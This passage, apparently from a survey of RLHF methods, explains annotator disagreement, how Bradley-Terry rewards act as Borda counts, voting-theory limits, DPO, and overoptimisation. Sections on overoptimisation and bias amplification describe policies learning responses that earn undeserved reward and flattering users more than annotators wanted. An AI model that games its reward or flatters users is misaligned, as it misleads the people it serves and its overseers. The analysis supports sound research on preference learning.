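| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues describe keeping every rating as 53% more effective than majority voting, and conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many labels (5,475 instead of 1,761), and they don't report a comparison using equal amounts of data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, so keeping only those they agreed on left around 260, which may be why this method did so badly.

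Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves one label per response and discards the disagreement. So neither the amount of data nor the preserved disagreement can fully explain why majority voting did worse. Majority voting may have done worse because there was often no majority. Two people who give different ratings always tie, and so do three people who choose 1, 2 and 5. The researchers broke ties at random, which would explain why majority voting did little better than picking one rating at random. The experiment is good evidence against majority votes among three people on a five-point scale, but much weaker evidence that preserving disagreement makes models safer.

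### Differences within groups

People in the same group also disagreed a great deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 among both women and men. Agreement within each gender would be much higher if men shared one view of toxicity and women another.

The regression results lead to the same conclusion. The model places each rating on a hidden scale, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1.81. The largest difference between ethnic groups on that scale, for sensitivity, is 0.46. If randomly picked Black and White participants who were otherwise similar rated the same response, the Black participant would place it higher at most 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. For toxicity, a woman would give a higher rating than an otherwise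 similar man at most 53% of the time.

Some of the variation within groups is inconsistency or carelessness, which can hide real differences between groups. The study can't measure how much, because no annotator rated the same response twice. Small but consistent differences between groups can also affect a model trained on thousands of labels. Still, an annotator's gender or ethnicity poorly predicts how that person will judge a response.

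### Whether quotas would help

A developer could recruit annotators in proportion to the population, or in equal numbers from each group. The developer could then at least notice if older people, for example, found a response less helpful. Collecting more labels from a convenience sample of young graduates could not reveal this.

Quotas can be illegal, as they were for OpenAI, and they are difficult to fill. Outside the United States and Britain, most workers on Prolific live in Europe and North America, so Kirk and colleagues ran separate studies in 33 countries to stop a few countries from dominating. Even then, a person who works online in English may have little in common with most people in their country.

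It is also hard to decide which characteristics need quotas. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analysed the World Values Survey and found that religion, income or occupation predicted some values much better than country did. Setting quotas for every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impractical, because five characteristics with four categories each make 1,024 combinations, and a panel of 100 people would leave most of them empty.

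Even detailed profiles predict values poorly. Zhu and colleagues described people by 11 characteristics, including country, age, occupation, education and religion, and discarded cases in which people with identical profiles gave different answers. A model they trained on the remaining profiles correctly predicted 48.6% of answers from people with new profiles, and GPT-4o did about as well. Better models might be more accurate, but these results give little reason to assume that a person who fills a quota shares the views of everyone with the same profile.

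It is also unclear how much weight each group should have. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate the opinions of demographic groups and compared the combined results with real surveys. Giving every group equal weight matched the surveys slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated share of the population. This evidence is indirect, and real annotators might give a different result, because the opinions were simulated and the models made larger errors on the larger groups.

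Quotas may also make no difference to the finished model. Suppose a religious minority makes up 10% of users. In that minority, 80% prefer a reply that mentions faith, compared with 40% of everybody else. A panel without the minority gives this reply 40% of its votes, and a perfectly representative panel gives it

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44

or 44%. A single reward model would favour the secular reply in both cases, unless the developer used a voting rule that protects minorities. If the model never writes a reply that mentions faith, even the 44% stays invisible. Quotas are therefore most useful for finding out where groups differ, and developers still need varied responses and a way to act on the results.

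### Separating human feedback from pretraining

A model's cultural leaning could come from its base model's training text, from demonstrations or from comparisons. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the leaning to the predominance of English in the training text. The Hindi results from Meta's survey fit this explanation, since text in a language tends to reflect the values of the people who write it. But developers may also collect less feedback in Hindi, and because the survey tested models only after all their training, it can't show which stage caused the leaning.

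Preference training can change the values a model expresses. Ali's experiments used the same base models and varied only the raters. In Meta's experiments, the same Llama models became more traditional or more secular depending on the labels. Llama could also write traditional responses when asked for variety, so preference training may mainly change which values appear by default.

Researchers have to compare models before and after developers' own training to find out whether it moved them towards particular groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023), which Jo (2026) cites in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* as finding that fine-tuned models leaned left, compared models' answers with American opinion polls. The base models came closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, whereas OpenAI's models trained with human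 feedback came closer to liberals, graduates and people on high incomes. This is fairly good evidence that the later training moved the models, but it doesn't show that RLHF was responsible, because that training also included supervised fine-tuning.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Michael Ryan, William Held and Diyi Yang, 2024) tested how fine-tuning and preference training affected models' handling of English dialects, other languages and opinions from different countries. The training made the models better at some English dialects than others and closer to some countries' opinions than others, but it also improved their abilities in several other languages. Training on mostly English preferences can therefore help people who speak another language while moving a model away from their opinions. Outsiders can't repeat this test on most commercial assistants,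 because developers rarely release the base models.

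## Combining conflicting judgements into one reward

A more varied group of annotators produces more conflicting labels, which the developer still has to combine into one reward for each response. Developers usually fit a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons, ignoring who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the resulting rewards measure when people disagree.

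They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, her mood, her reading of the instructions, and whether the developer asked her to judge helpfulness or harmlessness.

### What a Bradley-Terry reward measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, rewards learned with the Bradley-Terry model rank responses by Borda count, a response's average chance of beating the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

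Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to his brother. Response A advises against it, B sets out the considerations, and C advises him to lend it. 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The Borda counts are

A: (0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.60

B: (0.4 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 0.70

C: (0.4 + 0.0) ÷ 2 = 0.20

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to B and most prefer A to C.

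This happens because a single set of rewards can't match all three results. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong. Here the fitted rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first response | Prediction from the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
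| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but A's average is still 60%, B's is 70% and C's is 20%. In a Bradley-Terry model, a response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average, so the rewards and the Borda counts put the responses in the same order.

The proof assumes that the developer picks pairs uniformly at random and that the reward model can give each response any reward. Real reward models don't meet these conditions exactly, so they follow the Borda count only approximately. In a small simulation, the fitted rewards agreed closely with the Borda count. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO, the method that Ali and colleagues used, produces the same ordering.

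There is a case for B, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Someone who wants an assistant to avoid upsetting people might choose the Borda count deliberately. But most developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model probably don't realise that they are choosing a voting rule.

### How the other responses affect the winner

If the developer removes C from the example, A beats B with 60%, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

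The same thing can happen if C merely becomes rarer. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to models that write some responses more often than others. Each response's score is then its chance of beating a response sampled from the model. In the example, B wins if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses, and A wins if C makes up less. A developer who samples more varied responses, as Meta did for Community Alignment, may therefore change the ranking of responses that were already in the data.

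Shirali and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% changes the winner. But the two leading responses are almost tied, so users would lose little from the change.

They found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The third of the four answers won the Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. Moderately changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the winner. The survey was about cars, and the researchers used a formula to estimate how strong each group's preferences were, so the result is weak evidence about how often this happens with assistants.

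### Losses that comparisons don't record

Comparisons also record little about how strongly people feel. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 from response A, compared with B, and 20% lose 10. The average effect of A is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2

but if people always choose what is better for them, A wins four comparisons in five.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the advice for most students but badly hurts those who need the money.

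Real choices contain some information about how strong a preference is, because people choose more consistently when they care more. If each person in the numerical example followed the Bradley-Terry formula, those who gain 1 would choose A 73% of the time and those who lose 10 would almost never choose it. A would still win, but with 58% of comparisons instead of 80%. Someone who loses 5 would already reject A more than 99% of the time, so a loss of 10 would look almost the same in the data.

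Collecting more comparisons can't fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations in which option A is worth 0 to everyone. In one, half the people value option B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In the other, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so A is better on average. If people always pick the option they value more, both populations split evenly between A and B. A method that uses only these choices must give the same answer for both populations, so it will be wrong about at least one.

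The Borda order does match the order of average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Careless clicks fit this condition reasonably well, but the Pell Grant example fits it poorly because one answer matters a great deal to a particular group.

Giving little weight to extreme preferences can also be useful because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous. For example, a small group that passionately wants insulting jokes about a minority shouldn't necessarily get them.

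### Misreporting preferences

When a developer combines labels by Borda count, annotators can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. In the example about lending money, B wins even though 60% of annotators like A best. If that 60% all claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls from 0.70 to 0.40 and C's rises to 0.50, so A wins with 0.60. A would win even if only just over a third of them lied.

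Siththaranjan and colleagues take this incentive from voting theory and don't show that annotators act on it. Most paid annotators would find that difficult because they don't know which other responses the developer will compare, and they gain nothing if a particular response wins. The risk is greater when a company trains on feedback from its own users, because an organised group could submit many ratings and would benefit from the changed model.

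Changing the voting rule wouldn't remove the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule that always picks a single winner from three or more possible winners either gives one voter complete control or sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average value a training method can lose because it learns only from comparisons. They define a method's distortion as

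distortion = best achievable average value ÷ average value the method achieves

for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the value they could have had.

They assume that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses between x and y according to a personal Bradley-Terry formula:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of x − value of y)))

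The number β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 99% of the time, β is about 4.6.

Even with unlimited data, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose about 19% of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and all others at 0.1. With β at 4.6, the minority's strong preference for that response offsets the majority's weak preference against it, and every pair of responses splits 50–50. The minority's favourite has an average value of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but the comparisons don't show this difference, so a developer choosing among many responses will almost certainly pick a worse one.

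Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with a proposed alternative, Nash learning from human feedback. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it does not fit rewards. In the example about lending money, it would choose A. When preferences are circular, it mixes several responses. The table gives the bounds for β = 4.6. Its last column covers the more realistic case in which the developer limits how far training can move the policy from its starting model.

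| Method | Worst-case distortion, no limit on change | Worst-case distortion, limited change |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least 2.34 | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | No such guarantee; can grow exponentially with β |

RLHF can do so badly in the last case because its rewards depend on comparisons with responses that the policy may never write. Suppose most users love response c, slightly like a and see no value in b, while a tiny minority loves only b. Both a and b usually lose to c, but b can lose slightly less often because of the minority. If most comparisons involve c, b then gets a higher reward than a. If the starting model almost never writes c and training can do little to change that, the policy learns to write b instead of a, even though b is worthless to nearly everyone.

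This supports Lambert's advice to collect comparisons on responses like those the policy generates. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses match the policy's. They show that its distortion has no limit when the developer chooses which responses to pair instead of drawing them independently.

These results are a good reason to test Nash learning, but they don't show that it produces better assistants. They concern worst cases, which may be rare. They also assume that everyone chooses equally reliably, so that a person who picks one response more consistently must value it more. In practice, a careful annotator may appear to have stronger preferences than a careless one with the same views. Because Nash learning also uses only comparisons, it would choose the response that wins 58% of the time in the earlier example, despite the minority's large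 loss.

### Dropping disputed pairs

Developers who want to keep Bradley-Terry rewards can change the labels instead. In the example about lending money, keeping every label gives B the highest reward. If they keep only the majority's choice for each pair, A beats both B and C and gets the highest reward. If they drop every pair with less than 75% agreement, only the comparison of B with C remains, and A's reward depends on what the model learned from other prompts.

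Majority labels also hide the size of the minority, because a pair that split raters 80–20 gets the same label as a unanimous one. Ali and colleagues' poor results for majority voting are weak evidence about this problem, since their three raters often had no majority.

Two studies seem to conflict on whether clear-cut pairs make better training data. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons and calculated the difference between its rewards for the two responses in each pair. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest differences and used it in RLHF. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies' answers against the responses the dataset's annotators had preferred.

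For Llama-2-7B, the policy won 80.1% of these contests when the reward model had trained on all the pairs and 89.8% when it had trained on the 60% with the largest differences. With random subsets, the policy won at most 80.5%. Filtering also raised the win rate by at best 10.7 points for Mistral-7B and 5.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. Lin and colleagues report the best of several subset sizes for each model, which somewhat exaggerates the gains. Results generally got worse when they kept less than half the pairs, possibly because the reward model then learned too simple a measure of quality.

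Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, favour training on comparisons with a range of annotator agreement. They took summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues that more than one person had judged, and made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One set had the pairs with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one had a spread of levels, and one was a random sample. The reward model trained on the spread was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out pairs, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

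They also checked how well each model's rewards matched experts' ratings of news summaries. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rewards and ratings put the summaries in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
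| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that pairs with different levels of agreement teach different aspects of quality. That may be true, but they also say that the random set closely resembled the spread. If so, the gap between 0.35 and 0.69 for factual consistency suggests that two similar sets of 2,000 pairs can give very different results by chance. The lowest-agreement set's poor performance is more convincing, because that set came last on all four qualities.

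The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the least clear pairs helped least, and training only on the clearest pairs was worse than including some harder ones. They also measured clarity differently, Gooding and Mansoor by agreement between people and Lin and colleagues by a reward model's confidence. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave more consistent verdicts on pairs with larger differences in reward. But reward models can assign equally large differences to pairs that people disagree about, so filtering by a reward model's confidence may keep many of the disputed pairs that filtering by human votes would remove.

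Neither study measured what filtering does to minorities. Dropping disputed pairs removes careless labels, but it also removes the cases where a minority visibly objected. That is probably worthwhile for questions of fact, but not where users want different things.

### Recording disagreement in the reward

A developer can keep disputed pairs but train the reward model to treat them as close. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, did this by adding a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss. They had a language model judge each pair ten times, and calculated

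margin = |votes for the first response − 5| ÷ 5

A vote of ten to none gives a margin of 1, eight to two gives 0.6, and five to five gives 0. Training subtracts this margin from the difference in rewards, as Wang and colleagues did with strength of preference.

To test the method, three people estimated how many of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs where several answers could be right, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the other 44 pairs, where only one answer could be right, it hardly changed (0.802 and 0.799). The gain is small enough to be due to chance. Also, both the ten votes and the test data are guesses about what people would prefer rather than records of their actual choices.

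Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of rewards for each response. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose one response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first is better on average, but a cautious developer can compare the rewards near the bottom of each range. If the rewards follow bell curves, 1% of the first response's rewards fall below −2.65 and 1% of the second's fall below −0.16, so this developer would choose the second response.

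They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, where the hidden context was whether the annotator had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard, because a reward model could otherwise infer the standard from the prompt. They then used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

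| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of rewards, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of rewards, using the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the cautious end of the predicted range reduced the number of failures to 25, from 47 with the ordinary model trained on both kinds of label. Predicting a range didn't help by itself. The researchers didn't train a policy with these rewards, so it's unclear how much safer an assistant would become. They also created much of the disagreement themselves by mixing two sets of instructions, and disagreement between people may be harder to detect.

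A cautious rule suits jailbreaks because the people who object to a harmful answer are usually right. On political or religious questions, the same rule would favour the answer that offends the fewest people, which may be so bland that nobody finds it useful.

### Separate rewards and the worst-off group

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group of annotators, or one that adapts to each user. Gölz and colleagues cite several such proposals, some of which group people by their choices instead of their demographics. This makes sense because age, gender and ethnicity predict individual judgements poorly. Separate rewards would solve the Pell Grant problem if the chatbot knew which students had low incomes.

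If every user gets the same policy, the developer still has to combine the groups' rewards. Averaging them helps a minority only if it is large enough or its preferences are strong enough. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead trains the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group has the lowest reward.

Protecting the worst-off group by choosing the response with the highest minimum reward across groups requires information that comparisons don't contain. Suppose group 1's rewards are 3 for response X and 1 for Y, and group 2's are 0 for X and 1 for Y. The minimum is 0 for X and 1 for Y, so this rule chooses Y. If the developer adds 5 to both of group 2's rewards, the minimum becomes 3 for X and stays 1 for Y, so the rule chooses X. Both versions fit group 2's choices equally well, because choice probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model depend only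 on differences between rewards. Averaging the groups' rewards avoids this problem, because adding 5 raises the averages for X and Y equally.

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under weak conditions, a weighted average of the groups' rewards is the only combination that ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. A developer may still be right to protect the worst-off group, but must first decide what counts as doing badly, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model's usual answer. Even then, this protection can give a very small group a veto.

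A developer can't calculate the average from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction, because these pairs contain information about how much people differ. Storing an anonymous number for each annotator takes almost no extra resources and makes this correction possible later. Training a separate reward model for each type of user would make better use of the data, but it would need much more computing and storage.

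### The case for a single reward

An assistant needs a default answer for a new user the developer knows nothing about. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better when a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Two people who ask whether a vaccine is safe should get the same facts, whatever they would like to hear.

Personalised rewards could undermine this. If a user tends to prefer answers that agree with her, a reward fitted to her choices will favour agreement. If many people's assistants do the same, users with opposing politics may get different accounts of the same event. The risk depends on what the developer personalises. Letting users choose the length and format of answers would deal with many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with little risk of flattery or division.

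A single answer can also satisfy people who would have chosen different ones. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, and for 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses. The researchers give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

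Chua and colleagues argue that training towards one winner discards valid answers. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would also give about 80% of prompts two or more responses that a majority accepted. Their figures can equally support a single default answer, since 106 of the 107 prompts had at least one response that a majority accepted. An ordinary reward model can also give two good answers similar rewards, in which case the second disappears only if later training concentrates on the first.

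Theory can show which response each rule would select from a given set of votes, and that comparisons alone can't reveal average value. Whether a developer should favour the average user, the majority or the worst-off group is a moral choice that theory can't settle. Theory also can't show how often the choice of rule matters in practice, but researchers could measure this by having a large group rank the same responses to several thousand ordinary prompts and counting how often the Borda winner loses a direct vote against another response.

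## Optimising the model, and the annotator biases this amplifies

In the last stage of RLHF, training steers the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. This can turn a slight preference among annotators into something the assistant does almost every time.

### One training step

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues sampled 256,000 responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, so the policy answered each prompt about eight times. They worked in rounds of 512 responses, and each round had four steps:

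1. The policy writes a response to each prompt, drawing every token at random according to its probabilities.
2. The reward model scores each response.
3. The training program subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy makes a response more likely than the starting SFT model did.
4. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes responses that did better than expected more likely, and the others less likely.

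The penalty for one response is

penalty = β × log(policy's probability ÷ starting model's probability)

The average of this penalty over the policy's responses is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If a response is 100 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model, the penalty is 0.02 × 4.6, or 0.09. Changes to single tokens add up, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Doubling the probability of every token in a 50-token response gives a penalty of 0.02 × 50 × 0.69, or 0.69.

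The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text that annotators compared, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. It also discourages the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

PPO judges whether a response is better than expected by using a second model, which OpenAI started as a copy of the reward model. This model predicts the reward from the prompt and the text so far. If it predicts 0.5, PPO raises the probability of the response's tokens when the response earns 0.9 after the penalty, and lowers it when the response earns 0.2.

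PPO also limits how much each round can change the policy. Once a token's probability has moved by 20% in the intended direction, moving it further in that round brings no benefit. One batch of misleading scores therefore does little damage, but InstructGPT's 500 rounds could still change the policy a great deal.

### How a modest majority becomes near-uniform behaviour

Leaving aside one addition that OpenAI made, the training tries to maximise

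average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

This problem has a known ideal solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as the basis of their own method. For each prompt, the ideal policy is

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B. A Bradley-Terry model fits this with a reward gap of log(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 1, the new policy writes A 70% of the time, which matches the annotators. If β is 0.1, the gap is multiplied by ten, so the odds in favour of A become about 4,800 to 1 and the policy writes A 99.98% of the time.

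| Annotators who prefer A | Policy writes A, β = 1 | Policy writes A, β = 0.5 | Policy writes A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | Over 99.99% |

This happens because variety adds nothing to the reward. Switching from an even mix to A alone raises the average reward by half the gap, or 0.42. It also raises the KL divergence by 0.69, which adds a penalty of 0.69 when β is 1 but only 0.07 when β is 0.1.

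The result also depends on the starting model. If it wrote A a thousand times less often than B, the same training with a β of 0.1 would raise A's share to only 83%. Real training also stops before it reaches the ideal policy, so InstructGPT was probably less extreme than its β of 0.02 implies.

Amplifying a majority preference is useful when the majority is right. If 70% of annotators notice that a dose is wrong, the policy can learn to give the correct dose almost every time, making it more reliable than the individual labels. But if 70% prefer bullet points, nearly everyone gets bullet points, and if 70% prefer an answer because it flatters the user, the policy flatters users far more consistently than any annotator wanted.

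### What InstructGPT gained and lost

InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 reflects training on both demonstrations and comparisons. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to the largest SFT model's about 73% of the time, which better measures what the comparisons added.

Some of the gains were in accuracy. In tasks such as summarisation, where responses should use only the text in the prompt, InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time and GPT-3 models 41%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest InstructGPT model gave truthful and informative answers to 69% of questions in the standard test. The figure was 25% for GPT-3 and 27% for the largest SFT model, so nearly all of the improvement came after SFT. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT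 also produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of social bias.

The losses that RLHF caused on older tasks were sizeable at first. These are the scores of the largest models, all on scales from 0 to 100, when the prompt included worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with original training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
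| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the version OpenAI called InstructGPT. To train it, OpenAI mixed in eight passages of GPT-3's original training text for every response the policy wrote. Adding this text hardly changed how much annotators liked the responses.

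A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Ouyang and colleagues tried values of β up to 2, 100 times the usual value, on their smallest model. The reward fell sharply, and the reading scores still did not fully recover, probably because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts and so does little to protect abilities that those prompts rarely require.

### Direct preference optimisation

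Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues developed, does without a separate reward model by rearranging the formula for the ideal policy to give the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability) + β × log Z

Z is hard to calculate because it depends on every possible response. But Z is the same for any two responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. A developer can therefore put the policy's probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on annotators' choices.

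Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the response the annotator chose and halved that of the other. The implied rewards of the two responses are then 0.07 and −0.07, so the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.53, and the loss is 0.63. If 70% of annotators prefer one response, training must raise its probability about 4,800-fold relative to the other for the formula to give that choice a probability of 0.7, so DPO amplifies majority preferences just as RLHF does.

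In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation. It is also much simpler, because the developer doesn't have to train a reward model or sample responses during training. But it learns from the same comparisons as RLHF, so careless labels, leading instructions and an unrepresentative team of annotators affect it too. Since it usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, annotators don't judge the new kinds of response the policy starts to write.

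### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality people perceive levels off or falls. Measuring it takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the true or "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on 90% of them, and optimised policies against the smaller models.

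They tried reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model, and the fall comes earlier when b is larger. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, best-of-n would do best at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

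Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score's peak and delayed its fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, but it did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

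Simple random error in the rewards cannot explain the fall. If a reward equals true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, choosing responses with higher rewards partly selects for favourable noise but still raises true quality on average. A fall suggests that some kinds of response systematically get more reward than they deserve, and that the policy has learned to produce them.

The gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, so overoptimisation can come entirely from what a reward model fails to learn, even without careless annotators. But the gold model had itself learned from OpenAI's annotators. If they all liked flattery, flattery would raise the gold score and would count as an improvement in the experiment.

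DPO is also prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

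√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Increasing K helps only until it reaches about log M. Beyond that, the policy has used up what the comparisons can teach it and risks overoptimisation.

The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only about 40%, and another doubling would add less than 3%. Growth remained slow when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. However, they selected or reweighted sampled responses without training a policy, and used no human judges. For the smallest reward model, growth proportional to log M fitted about equally well.

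### Biases that high agreement can't reveal

When annotators share a bias, they agree with one another more often, which makes their labels look better. A reward model that learns the bias also predicts held-out labels more accurately. Training a policy against this reward model then makes the biased behaviour more common, and annotators with the same bias approve of it when they judge the finished model.

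Amplifying annotator biases is different from overoptimisation, in which people notice that the responses have got worse. The two can occur together, and separating them requires measuring both how far annotators favour a behaviour and how much more often the policy shows it after training.

### Length and formatting

Annotators often have good reason to prefer a longer answer. For example, they may prefer a 200-word recipe to a 100-word one because it includes the oven temperature. A reward model trained on that preference may learn to reward including the temperature, or it may just learn to reward length. If it rewards length, the policy can raise its reward by writing 400 words, even though no annotator asked for a recipe that long.

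Both effects probably contributed to the summarising results of Stiennon and colleagues, where length explained part of RLHF's advantage but not all of it.

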